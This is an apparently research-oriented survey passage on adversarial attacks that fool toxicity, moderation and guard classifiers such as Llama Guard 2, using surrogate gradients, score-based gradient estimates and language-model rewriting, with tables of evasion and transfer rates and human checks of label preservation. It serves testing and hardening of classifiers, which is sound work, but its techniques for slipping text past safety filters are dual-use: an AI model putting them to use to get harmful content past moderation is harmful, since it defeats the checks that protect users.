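GBDA's search produces a probability for every token at every position, so a program can keep sampling new versions of the text. Guo and colleagues used these samples to attack classifiers not used in the search. They ran the search on a GPT-2 news classifier, then sent samples to a BERT classifier until it mislabelled one, up to 1,000 per text. BERT received plain text and returned only a label. The table compares the results on AG News with those of three attacks that replace words using BERT's scores. BERT's accuracy before the attacks was 95.1%.

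| Attack | Output needed from BERT | Accuracy after | Queries per text | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, tuned on GPT-2 | Label | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | Score | 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 |
| TextFooler | Score | 12.6% | 357 | 0.57 |
| BAE | Score | 13.0% | 419 | 0.75 |

Most of the 107 queries probably went to texts on which the attack failed. If the average includes failures, 8.8% of the texts used all 1,000 draws and account for 88 of the 107, while the other texts needed only about 20 draws each on average. The same draws cut the accuracy of news classifiers built on ALBERT and RoBERTa to 7.5% and 10.7%, so the errors aren't specific to BERT.

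As with full access, repeated sampling explains part of this success. The program uses BERT's own labels to determine when to stop, so the result doesn't mean that a typical text made against GPT-2 also fools BERT.

Similar training data helps too. The GPT-2 and BERT classifiers were trained on the same news items, so Guo and colleagues also tried surrogates trained on a different kind of review than the target was. The table shows BERT's accuracy after the attack, with the number of queries in brackets.

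| BERT classifier trained on | GPT-2 surrogate trained on the same reviews | GPT-2 surrogate trained on the other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2.6% (43) | 26.1% (319) |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 8.5% (116) | 11.1% (138) |

A surrogate trained on film reviews was much less useful for attacking the business-review classifier than one trained on business reviews, but using a business-review surrogate to attack the film-review classifier made little difference. In every case, the surrogate and the target had the same task of separating positive reviews from negative ones.

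### Transfer to a guard model with different rules

The texts that Furniturewala and Zubiaga generated to fool BERT and RoBERTa had much less effect on Llama Guard 2. The transfer rate in the table is the share of texts that Llama Guard 2 labelled correctly before the change but wrongly after it.

| Texts made against | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
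| Transfer rate | 3.1% | 1.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Transfer rate, toxic texts only | 26.3% | 18.9% | 42.2% | 30.8% |
| Guard's accuracy on originals | 90.5% | 90.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Guard's accuracy on altered texts | 88.3% | 90.0% | 60.6% | 63.6% |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference between the datasets to the guard's rules. Llama Guard 2 has a category for hate, which covers ToxiGen's statements about minority groups, but none for the rude comments that count as toxic in Jigsaw. Before any attack, the guard flagged only about 6.5% of Jigsaw's toxic comments. That left very few correctly flagged comments for the attack to change, so the 18.9% and 26.3% are calculated from a few dozen comments at most.

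Most of the other Jigsaw texts were harmless comments that BERT or RoBERTa had labelled toxic after the change. A guard that allows nearly every comment will allow those too. The low Jigsaw rates thus reflect different rules and are weak evidence of how robust the guard is.

ToxiGen is the fairer test, and the transfer rates on it are far below the 80% success rate of the direct attack on Llama Guard 2. But the direct attack could revise each text several times using the guard's own gradient, while each transferred text had one attempt. If every new version had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one of 20 versions would succeed 96% of the time. Versions of the same text are not independent, but sampling many of them, as GBDA does, would probably have raised the rate. However, some of the transfers may have succeeded by chance. The guard was wrong on almost a third of the original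 statements, so it may have been close to its threshold on many others, where any rewording could change the label.

On both datasets, adversarial texts generated against BERT transferred over 1.7 times as often as those generated against RoBERTa, although the paper concludes that transfer depends on the dataset and not on the architecture.

The two studies differ in training data, rules and number of attempts, so comparing them can't show which of these matters most. The review experiment suggests that changing the training data alone can have a large effect, since doing so made BERT's accuracy on Yelp ten times as high. The kind of change to the text probably matters as well. In *EvoHarmBench* (2026), readable rewrites optimised against one moderation model kept 66% to 73% of their effect on other models without further adjustment.

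### Imitating an attack, and steering with a surrogate

Researchers used surrogates against closed toxicity classifiers before GBDA. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) ran a gradient-based attack on their own classifier and trained a small network to imitate the attack. The attack changes single characters, and the network learned which character to change and what to replace it with. The trained network needed no gradient and was 19 to 39 times as fast as versions of the original attack that needed about as many changes.

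The network changed a commercial classifier's label on 42% of 136 toxic comments, counting changes from "toxic" to "uncertain". Annotators called 87.6% of altered toxic comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones, so the alterations mostly preserved the true labels. But the alterations are misspellings, so the experiment doesn't show whether an imitator could learn to write fluent adversarial text.

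*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) steers a language model with a surrogate's gradient and does not query the target while generating text. The surrogate is GPT-2 with one added layer of about a thousand parameters, trained on a different dataset for the same task. The program keeps the first half of the original text and has GPT-2 write the rest, while PPLM's method shifts GPT-2's stored activations towards a wrong label. The program makes only one attempt per text.

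Q-faker fooled classifiers of sensitive information on 54.6% and 43.3% of the texts in two datasets, but spam classifiers on only 5.1% and 0.7% in two others. Attacks that used the target's scores, with a limit of ten queries, fooled the classifiers on at most 3.4% of the texts in any of the four datasets. The limit favours Q-faker, because such attacks normally use hundreds of queries.

Q-faker's success rate also compares the classifier's decision with the label of the original text. If the second half of a message contained the sensitive detail and GPT-2 replaced it, a classifier that labels the new message harmless is correct, but the attack still counts as a success. Keeping the first half makes the new message start on the same subject, but doesn't guarantee that it still breaks the rule.

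### Estimating a gradient from scores

With score access, a tester can in principle measure the gradient by shifting the input slightly and observing how the score changes. Let s(x) be the score for embeddings x, u a random direction and μ a small distance. On either side of x, the score is approximately

s(x + μu) ≈ s(x) + μ ∇s · u + ½ μ² uᵀHu

s(x − μu) ≈ s(x) − μ ∇s · u + ½ μ² uᵀHu

where H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the score curves. Subtracting the second line from the first removes both s(x) and the curvature, which leaves the two-point estimate of the slope along u:

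∇s · u ≈ [s(x + μu) − s(x − μu)] / 2μ

Multiplying this slope by u gives a rough estimate of the whole gradient, and averaging over N random directions improves it:

g = (1/N) · Σᵢ uᵢ · [s(x + μuᵢ) − s(x − μuᵢ)] / 2μ

If the entries of u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of uuᵀ is the identity matrix, so the average of (∇s · u)u is ∇s.

Suppose the business board's classifier gives a post a "sport" score of 0.62, and the true gradient for a two-number embedding is (0.3, −0.4). With μ at 0.1, shifting the embedding forward and then back along (1, 1) gives scores of 0.61 and 0.63, a slope of −0.1 and an estimate of (−0.1, −0.1). Doing the same along (1, −1) gives scores of 0.69 and 0.55, a slope of 0.7 and an estimate of (0.7, −0.7). Both estimates are poor, but their average equals the true gradient, (0.3, −0.4).

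#### The cost of many dimensions

A tester could instead shift one number at a time. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which applies the random-direction method to document images, points out that this takes 2d queries per step for d numbers, while q random directions take 2q. A text of 25 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding has 102,400 numbers, so shifting each one would take 204,800 queries per step, compared with 32 for 16 random directions.

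This saving makes the gradient estimate less accurate. With N random directions in D dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(N/(N + D)), where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. For 16 directions and 102,400 dimensions, it is about 0.01. Raising it to 0.7 would take about as many directions as dimensions. A step along this estimate still tends to lower the score, but by much less than an equally long step along the true gradient.

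The distance μ must be moderate, because a large μ blurs the details of the score and a small one magnifies noise. For example, if a service rounds its scores to two decimals, the difference between two scores can be off by 0.01, which becomes an error of 0.5 in the slope when μ is 0.01. The method is almost useless with label-only access, because the two decisions are nearly always the same, which makes the estimated slope zero.

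A closed classifier also accepts only text, so a tester can't shift its embeddings. They can instead shift the embeddings of a language model they run themselves and use the classifier to score the model's output.

### Less toxic output through estimated gradients

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses this approach to make a language model's output less toxic. Its method, TIDE, adds random noise to the embeddings of the prompt, has the model write a 20-token continuation for each noisy version, and scores the continuations with Perspective API. It uses the scores to estimate a gradient for the prompt's embeddings, then moves the embeddings a step in the direction that lowers toxicity. It stops once the toxicity score is below 0.5.

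TIDE uses a one-sided version of the estimate, [s(x + μu) − s(x)] / μ. All N directions share the score s(x), so a step takes N + 1 generations instead of 2N. In this version, the curvature cancels only on average over many directions. The method also fixes the length of each step and keeps the embeddings from moving too far from the original prompt. The embeddings moved so little that the nearest tokens were always those of the original prompt.

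The researchers tested GPT-2 Large on 1,199 prompts chosen because they tend to provoke toxic text. Without steering, 63.9% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation out of three. TIDE, using eight random directions per step and about three steps per prompt, reduced this to 0.3% and raised perplexity from 4.13 to 5.53. RAD, which steers word choice with a trained reward model, reduced it to 12.0% at about the same perplexity.

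TIDE had an advantage in this comparison because it used the same scores to decide when to stop. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore also scored the continuations with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. On GPT-2's output, the average maximum toxicity with Detoxify was 0.114 for TIDE and 0.121 for RAD, a much smaller gap than with Perspective, where TIDE scored 0.156 and RAD 0.209. TIDE was also slower, taking 4.4 seconds per prompt while RAD took 0.6.

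A second study, *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), applied the same estimator to five chat models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. The score was the highest of the 13 category scores from OpenAI's moderation classifier, and the program stopped when that score fell below 0.1. Before steering, the classifier flagged each model's responses to between 17 and 278 of 2,000 harmful requests written to get around safety training. After steering, it flagged none for four of the models and 59 for the smallest, Gemma 3 1B. Here too, the study used the same classifier to guide the method and to evaluate the results.

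#### How can so few directions be enough?

Eight random directions were enough for most of the models in both studies, although by the formula above the resulting step should be almost random. Saglam and Kalogerias propose that reducing toxicity doesn't require an exact direction. Alternatively, nearly any shift in the prompt may give the model a new chance to write something harmless, and the program stops at the first success. In the second study, the results for Llama 3.1 hardly changed with the number of directions, even when there was only one.

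The RESTA defence, which adds random noise to the embeddings and takes a majority vote over the outputs, reduced the number of flagged cases for Llama 3.1 only from 218 to 199. But unlike the estimated-gradient method, RESTA doesn't use the classifier's scores to decide when to stop. A control with the estimated-gradient method's step size and stopping rule, but random directions, would show how much the estimated direction contributes.

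Neither study looked for classifier errors. Detoxify also gave TIDE's continuations low scores, so most of the steered text was probably less toxic rather than misclassified, as with PPLM.

Saglam and Kalogerias also tried reversing the direction to search for harmful responses, but this failed. They suggest that the scores started so low that the differences between them were mostly noise. A tester could have the same problem wherever a classifier is confident and correct. If the "sport" logit falls from 8 to 7, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9991, and a service that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 both times. A tester who has the weights can compute the gradient of the logit directly.

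### Rewriting under a query limit

A language model can also propose changes without any gradient, leaving the classifier's scores to determine which to keep. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, built a method of this kind, TREPAT, for classifiers of misinformation. It works as follows:

1. The program splits the text into fragments, usually sentences or long phrases.
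2. A language model rephrases each fragment, for example in a more informal style.
3. The program compares each rephrasing with the original and breaks it into separate changes.
4. A beam search applies these changes one after another, keeping the five versions that most reduce the classifier's probability for the original label.
5. If the changes run out, the language model rephrases the best version so far.

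Suppose the language model turns "The club sold its striker for a record fee" into "The club parted with its forward for a record sum". It has made three changes ("sold" to "parted with", "striker" to "forward" and "fee" to "sum"), and the last may change the classifier's decision on its own. The program discards changes that only add or delete words, and changes that affect more than a third of the text.

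Przybyła and colleagues allowed 50 queries per text, because social networks are thought to limit users to between 10 and 100 posts a day. The table shows how often each attack fooled a BERT classifier within this limit. The simple version skips steps 3 and 4 and submits the rephrasings whole.

| Task | Average length in words | BERT-Attack | TREPAT, full | TREPAT, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
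| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Partisan news | 709 | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-Attack never succeeded on the news articles because it begins by deleting each word in turn to find out which ones matter. For an article of 709 words, this uses up the query limit before the attack replaces any words. A modified version that picked words at random succeeded on 11% of the articles. With gradient access, one backward pass would estimate every word's influence and save hundreds of queries. TREPAT can instead save queries by testing a change to several words at once.

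The simple version fooled the classifier more often but changed the text more. On propaganda, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the original text averaged 0.54 for the simple version and 0.71 for the full version.

#### Did the meaning survive?

Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful texts with those of the strongest competing method in 350 cases, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT preserved the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. Its language seemed more natural in 52% to 59% of cases on three tasks, but in only 40% on fact-checking, where it sometimes repeated information or added phrases that didn't belong. When both linguists judged the same case, they agreed 75% of the time about meaning and 63% about naturalness, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

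These judgements are relative, so they don't show how many of TREPAT's texts kept their true labels. If both methods distort a claim, the less distorted version still ranks higher.

Language models pose a particular problem for tests of toxicity classifiers because, as Przybyła and colleagues noticed, they often replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes the same tendency. Its adversarial texts for hate speech and toxicity classifiers were less aggressive than the originals, so they may no longer have been toxic.

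TREPAT needs the classifier's score, which ordinary social network users don't see. Przybyła and colleagues chose this design so that operators could use the method but outsiders could not easily misuse it. ALICE, which adds a classifier's score to beam search, also works without gradients.

Fluency seems harder to achieve when the classifier returns only labels, without scores. *LBA* (2026) tested five label-only methods with very few queries, and GPT-4o rated 28% to 38% of the altered film reviews and 10% to 16% of the altered news items as fluent. But these methods replace individual words, which may explain the low figures as much as the lack of scores does.

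### Different tokenizers

All the attacks above submit plain text to the target, which applies its own tokenizer, so the surrogate and target do not need a shared vocabulary. However, differences between their tokenizers can still prevent an error from transferring. Suppose a surrogate misclassifies a post because it splits "refinancing" into "refin" and "ancing", and "refin" appeared mostly in business news. A target with a single token for the whole word may not make that mistake. An error that depends on the word's meaning, such as treating any mention of loans as business, is more likely to transfer.

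Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, give differences between tokenizers as one reason why gradient methods from image research don't carry over easily to text. Their own attack replaces whole words with synonyms and uses the scores of several surrogates instead of their gradients. It tries to lower

δ = Σₙ wₙ · (pₙ(true label) − highest pₙ of any other label)

where pₙ is the probability given by surrogate n and wₙ its weight. Since nobody knows in advance which surrogate most resembles the target, the program repeats the search with several different sets of weights. Suppose the differences in the brackets are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. With weights of one third each, δ is 0.10, so the group as a whole still favours the true label. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, δ is −0.06, and the same text counts as promising. The attack submits several candidates and succeeds if any of them fools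 the target, so it too benefits from repeated attempts.

Researchers studying detectors of AI-written text have also adapted a rewriting model to the detector's tokenizer, so that the detector's gradient can train the rewriting model.

Tokenizers also affect measurements of fluency. Saglam and Kalogerias measured the perplexity of each model's text with a larger model from the same family and got 3.54 for Llama 3.1 and 4.28 for Qwen3. When they used a single Qwen model to measure both, the order reversed, with Llama's text scoring 4.46 and Qwen's 4.09. They attribute this to differences in tokenization and training data. Perplexities from two attacks can therefore be reliably compared only if the same model measured both, and even then that model may assign lower perplexity to text from its own family.

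### How much the gradient adds

GBDA allows the closest comparison between attacks using the target's own gradient and attacks using a surrogate's, because the method and the BERT targets are the same in both settings. The table combines Guo and colleagues' results from both.

| Task | Accuracy, BERT's gradient | Accuracy, GPT-2's gradient | Similarity, BERT's gradient | Similarity, GPT-2's gradient |
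|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 3.5% | 8.8% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Yelp | 4.4% | 2.6% | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| IMDB | 1.8% | 8.5% | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The surrogate worked nearly as well as the target's own gradient on AG News and IMDB and better on Yelp, but it had up to 1,000 draws per text instead of 100, and its texts were less similar to the originals on all three tasks. In these experiments, using the target's gradient mainly reduced the number of attempts and the size of the changes. Guo and colleagues found that a weaker similarity penalty helps texts transfer, so a tester who relies on a surrogate may have to accept larger changes, which are more likely to change the true label.

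A method that needs fewer attempts can still take longer. Each gradient step requires a backward pass, and GBDA also runs a language model and a similarity model at each step, which is why Hou and colleagues found it slower than BERT-Attack on short texts. The number of queries matters most to an outside auditor, who may have to pay for each one or stay within a limit. A developer can easily run their own classifier thousands of times, so sampling and rewriting may be easier for them when errors are common.

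Gradients should help more when errors are rare or texts are long, because undirected attempts rarely succeed in those cases. The results for Llama Guard 2 and for news articles suggest this, but neither isolates the effect of using gradients. The direct attack on Llama Guard 2 had more attempts than the transferred texts, and no one ran a gradient-based attack on the news articles under the same 50-query limit.

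Surrogates are also less reliable because their usefulness depends on how closely they resemble the target, and an auditor of a closed classifier can't check this in advance. If texts made against a surrogate fail to fool the target, the target may be robust, or it may make different mistakes than the surrogate does.

Yuan and colleagues' test of T-PGD remains the clearest measure of the gradient's contribution. Random noise succeeded about half as often as the gradient, but the test counted changed decisions as successes, and people judged the labels only of texts made with the gradient. If larger random changes alter the true label more often, this ratio would understate the gradient's advantage.

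## Human judgements of fluency and true labels

A reported success means only that a classifier's decision differs from the label the tester expected. Suppose a program writes 100 posts meant to be about sport, and the business board's classifier allows 90 of them. If readers find that 50 of the 90 are really about stadium leases and share sales, the classifier made 40 errors and 50 correct decisions. Separating the errors from the correct decisions automatically would require a better classifier than the one under test, so people have to read the texts, or a sample of them.

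### Four measures that can disagree

Besides checking perplexity and label preservation, researchers ask people to judge whether generated text is clear and natural (its readability), and they measure its similarity to an original, usually with a sentence encoder.

The sentence "The striker signed a three-year contract" is about sport. If a program changes "striker" to "lawyer", the new sentence has low perplexity, reads well and closely resembles the original, but it fails as a test because it is no longer about sport. "striker inks 3yr deal, get in" has higher perplexity and shares few words with the original, yet it is a valid test because any football fan would give it the same label.

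### ToxiGen and ALICE

*TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) reports the fullest human evaluation of text steered by a classifier. The researchers had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half meant to be toxic and half harmless. Classifiers tend to miss toxic statements without swear words or slurs and to flag harmless mentions of minorities, so the researchers wanted both kinds. Each prompt listed five example sentences about one group, all toxic or all harmless, and GPT-3 added another in the same style.

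For most of the dataset, GPT-3 drew each word at random from its most likely candidates, a method called top-k sampling. The other 14,174 statements came from ALICE, which uses beam search and scores each candidate word w by

score(w) = λ_L · ln p_LM(w | text so far) + λ_C · ln p_CLF(text so far + w)

where p_LM is the language model's probability for the word and p_CLF is the classifier's probability for the wrong label. After a toxic prompt, ALICE favours words that make the classifier more confident that the text is harmless. After a harmless prompt, it favours words that make the text score as toxic.

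Hartvigsen and colleagues set both weights to 0.5, so each step ranked words by the product of the language model's and the classifier's probabilities, as in the Bayes' rule formula described earlier. ALICE kept 10 partial sentences at each step, up to a length of 30 tokens. It considered only the 100 most likely tokens because OpenAI's interface did not give GPT-3's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The classifier was HateBERT, a BERT model for abusive language, and ALICE used its scores but not its gradients.

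The steering formulas do not favour text that keeps its true label, so ALICE uses example sentences to address this. The table applies ALICE's formula to the opening "The club postponed its next", first after a prompt of five match reports and then without any examples. The probabilities are invented.

| Word | Classifier's "not sport" probability | Language model, after match reports | Score | Language model, no examples | Score |
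|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | 0.12 | 0.70 | −1.24 | 0.40 | −1.52 |
| fixture | 0.73 | 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.10 | −1.31 |
| meeting | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

With the match reports as examples, ALICE picks "fixture", which keeps the post about sport and gets it past the classifier. Without them, it picks "meeting", which changes the subject. The examples only shift the probabilities, though, so ALICE can still pick a harmless word if the classifier strongly favours it.

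### How often the label survived

Hartvigsen and colleagues took 125 prompts, 62 toxic and 63 harmless, and generated one statement from each with ALICE and one with top-k sampling. Three annotators rated every statement's harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Top-k sampling | ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that fooled HateBERT | 16.8% | 26.4% |
| Toxic prompts: statement was toxic | 67.7% | 40.3% |
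| Harmless prompts: statement was harmless | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Toxic prompts: mean harmfulness rating | 3.75 | 2.97 |

ALICE fooled the classifier 33 times, and top-k sampling fooled it 21 times. The gap of 9.6 percentage points is about 1.9 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The paper doesn't specify whether "fooled" means HateBERT disagreed with the annotators or with the prompt's intended label, and only a disagreement with the annotators would be an error.

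The fall in toxicity is much clearer (p < 0.001 for the mean rating). Of the 62 statements that ALICE wrote from toxic prompts, only 25 were toxic, compared with 42 for top-k sampling. A generator can get past the classifier by writing something harmless, which the classifier is right to allow. This gradual loss of the intended label, or label drift, also happened when PPLM steered GPT-2 away from toxicity. Hartvigsen and colleagues describe ALICE as effective for detoxifying text. GPT-3 rarely drifted in the other direction, from harmless prompts to toxic statements, even when the classifier's score rewarded it.

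#### A larger sample with a different result

An appendix to the same paper reports ratings of 8,960 more statements, and here ALICE preserved the labels more often. Annotators judged 66.9% of its statements from toxic prompts to be toxic, compared with 57.9% for top-k sampling. The difference between 40.3% and 66.9% is too large to be chance. The larger sample did not use the same prompts for both methods, so one possible explanation is that ALICE's statements came from prompts that more reliably produce toxic text. The small comparison is therefore a fairer test of ALICE's effect on a given prompt, but the larger sample better reflects what the dataset contains.

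The large sample is also better evidence that the classifier's scores help to find errors. HateBERT missed 59.0% of ALICE's toxic statements and 26.9% of those from top-k sampling. Multiplying each rate by the share of statements that were toxic gives a rough yield of valid tests. About 39 of every 100 statements ALICE generated from toxic prompts were both toxic and missed, compared with about 16 for top-k sampling. So ALICE finds more than twice as many errors even after people remove the drifted texts. But a third of its output from toxic prompts would have been wrongly labelled toxic without human review.

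#### Perplexity and passing as human

The drift did not show up as higher perplexity. ALICE's statements had an average perplexity of 23.5, against 105.3 for those from top-k sampling, after Hartvigsen and colleagues had dropped the roughly 10% of sentences above 500. Much of this gap probably comes from beam search, which looks for likely sentences, while top-k sampling picks words at random. This difference in decoding also affects the comparison of labels. A third set of statements, generated by beam search without the classifier, would show how much of the drift came from HateBERT's scores.

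In the main human evaluation, three annotators judged each of 792 statements from the dataset. For 90.5% of the statements, at least two of the three thought a person had written it. However, the sample contained no human-written statements for comparison, and annotators who assume that people write most sentences online would give similar answers whatever they read.

Dyrmishi and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of word-replacement attacks by mixing altered texts with originals. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals. They were more suspicious of unclear writing, suspecting 87% of the altered texts they found least clear and 26% of those they found clearest. Changing more words made participants more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether they gave the text its original label, which is another reason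 not to use naturalness as a substitute for label preservation.

### TaeBench: filtering a million attacks

Unlike ToxiGen, which generates new statements, *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) examines the more common kind of attack, which edits an existing text. It counts a toxic test as valid only if it fools the target classifier, is still toxic, has reasonable grammar, and reads like something a person might write.

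"Generating fluent adversarial inputs to test text moderation classifiers" ran 25 versions of six published attack algorithms, which change characters or replace words, on toxic comments and tweets. The attacks targeted three of the paper's own classifiers and produced 936,742 texts, which then went through four filters. After each filter, people checked 200 of the remaining texts.

| Stage | Texts left | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
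|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar checker | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Naturalness classifier | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Toxicity filter | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Three annotators judged each text's toxicity, three judged its naturalness, and a fourth person settled any disagreement. With samples of 200, the overall gains are about 2.0 standard errors for toxicity and 1.7 for naturalness, so the filters probably helped, but how much is uncertain. If the final percentages are right, the finished dataset still contains about 15,000 texts that are not toxic.

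The grammar checker removed 50,000 texts without improving the naturalness ratings. This fits the results of Dyrmishi and colleagues, who used the same program. The program found errors in 18% of their altered texts, while people reported newly introduced errors in 41%.

The toxicity filter kept a text only if two models both classified it as toxic. One was a prompted language model with 76% accuracy, and the other was a smaller classifier that Zhu and colleagues had trained on human labels. The filter removed 137,000 texts, far more than the roughly 48,000 that were not toxic according to the human check. Based on the percentages in the table, about three-quarters of the removed texts were toxic. At least one model misclassified each of these toxic texts, and they may include the subtle cases that are most useful for testing moderation classifiers. Removing them can make the test easier,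 even though the filter makes the labels cleaner.

Valid errors were much rarer for harmless texts. The same attacks produced 102,667 candidates from these texts, but only 4,193 (4%) passed the filters.

#### Transfer to other classifiers

Zhu and colleagues then ran the finished texts through four moderation systems that the attacks had not targeted. The table gives the results for texts based on Jigsaw comments. The figures for the original comments come from the 2024 version of the paper, which does not include NeMo Guardrails in that comparison.

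| System | Original toxic comments missed | TaeBench texts missed | Harmless adversarial texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 24.1% | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 3.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | – | 8.9% | 60.3% |

The attacks transferred well to Detoxify and Llama Guard, but OpenAI's classifier missed slightly fewer of the adversarial texts than of the original comments. The paper presents these figures as evidence that the attacks work in general, but they did not work against OpenAI's classifier on this dataset. On texts based on tweets, the classifier's miss rate rose from 24.9% to 36.4%. The adversarial and original texts also differ in more than the attack, because TaeBench contains only texts that two models recognised as toxic, and these may be easier for other classifiers to detect too.

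NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest toxic texts but flagged most of the harmless ones, while Llama Guard did the reverse. A ranking based on either column alone would mostly reflect how readily each system flags text.

#### Retraining on the filtered texts

Adding TaeBench to the training data of a DistilBERT classifier, a smaller version of BERT, cut the share of held-out TaeBench texts it missed from 75.0% to 14.6%. Training on the same number of unfiltered texts cut it to 16.6%, so the filtering made little difference. Detoxify missed slightly fewer texts after training on the unfiltered set (22.9%) than on the filtered one (23.3%). The held-out texts came from the same collection of attacks as the training texts, so these results are weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle new kinds of attack.

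Both classifiers also became more likely to flag harmless adversarial texts. The share flagged rose from 56.4% to 75.1% for DistilBERT and from 1.6% to 23.0% for Detoxify, although Detoxify's percentages match counts out of only 126 texts. When Zhu and colleagues added harmless adversarial texts, repeated often enough to balance the toxic ones, the shares fell to 53.0% and 4.0%, and both classifiers kept most of their improvement on toxic texts.

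### Naturalness and attack success

In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) asked whether natural-looking texts can fool classifiers as often as artificial ones. Their method finds the words that most influence a classifier and uses a small GPT-2 model to write new sentences around them. One version finds these words with gradients, and the other uses LIME, which removes words at random and measures how the classifier's predictions change.

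During training, GPT-2 learns to write a text from its influential words and the classifier's label. To generate a test, the researchers supply the words with the opposite label. For the business board, they might take "loan" and "pension", which push the classifier towards "business", and ask for a post about sport. They use the gradient to help choose the words, but not to guide GPT-2 as it writes.

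People judged whether 150 texts from each method contained hate speech. The baselines are TextFooler, which uses the classifier's scores to replace words, and HotFlip, which uses the classifier's gradient.

| Method | Rated natural | Fooled the original classifier | Fooled a second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 59% |
| HotFlip | 27% | 30% | 55% |
| *NaturalAdversaries*, LIME | 67% | 30% | 55% |
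| *NaturalAdversaries*, gradients | 73% | 21% | 36% |

The gradient version produced the most natural texts but had the lowest success rate. On a second task, deciding whether one statement follows from another, people rated 89% of its texts as natural, and it fooled the original classifier 27% of the time. For TextFooler, both figures were 57%. If naturalness and success were unrelated within each method, about 37% of TextFooler's hate-speech texts would be both natural and successful, compared with 15% for the gradient version. A developer who can have people discard the awkward texts might therefore find more usable errors with TextFooler.

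The gradient version's texts were somewhat more useful for retraining. Fine-tuning a classifier on 150 of them raised its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly flagged texts, from 55.0 to 56.7 on a separate hate-speech test. TextFooler's texts raised it to 55.6.

Success in this study depended on human labels, but Gabriel and colleagues counted a text as toxic if even one of its three annotators did. If each annotator independently had a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless text, 27% of harmless texts would be labelled toxic, and a classifier that allowed them would appear wrong.

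### Paraphrases that lose their label

Fluent paraphrasing also tends to soften text. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) modified 120 hateful texts with five attacks on three hate-speech classifiers. Four attacks changed characters or words, and the fifth used a language model to paraphrase the whole text. The paraphrases had the lowest perplexity for two of the three classifiers and evaded each classifier at least 82% of the time.

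The researchers then read samples of the results and judged whether each text was still hateful towards the same group. Only 35% to 44% of the paraphrases were, compared with 71% to 100% of the texts from the other attacks. The samples contained at most 30 texts for each attack and classifier, but the gap is large. The paraphrases had also scored lower on similarity, at 0.54 to 0.59 compared with 0.79 to 0.92 for the other texts, although they had scored better on perplexity.

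When the word-replacement attacks made a text no longer hateful, it was usually because they had changed the words that name the group. Shen and colleagues therefore prevented TextFooler from changing those words. The share of texts that were still hateful rose from 73% to 93%, depending on the classifier, to at least 95% for every classifier, and the attack's success rate fell by only 2 to 11 percentage points. Protecting the words that determine the label may be the easiest improvement for testers who edit existing texts.

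The studies measured different things, so their results for "quality" are hard to compare.

| Study | Perplexity | Readability | Similarity to a source | Label preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartvigsen and colleagues | Yes | People guessed whether the author was human | No source text | People rated harmfulness |
| Zhu and colleagues | No | People judged naturalness | Used as a limit in most attacks | People judged toxicity |
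| Gabriel and colleagues | No | People judged naturalness | No | People supplied the true labels |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | No | People judged clarity, grammar and signs of alteration | People rated whether the meaning survived | People labelled sentiment |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | No | Automatic scores | The researchers judged hatefulness |

GBDA's human test, in which people tried to spot the altered text, would have an entry only under readability.

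### When annotators disagree about toxicity

All these checks assume that people can agree on the true label. In ToxiGen, all three annotators chose the same class (toxic, ambiguous or harmless) for 55% of statements, and at least two agreed on 93%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators also disagree about text written by people, so the disagreement does not seem to be caused by machine generation. In *Latent Hatred* (2021), which collected tweets by people, all three annotators agreed on 46% of the texts, although they chose from a different set of labels.

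Agreement can be lower still. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27 for a large toxicity dataset and 0.24 for a chatbot safety dataset. Alpha also runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The three researchers who labelled the texts for *HateBench* reached 0.85, but they shared a specialism and a written definition, and many of their texts were plain chatbot refusals, which are easy to recognise.

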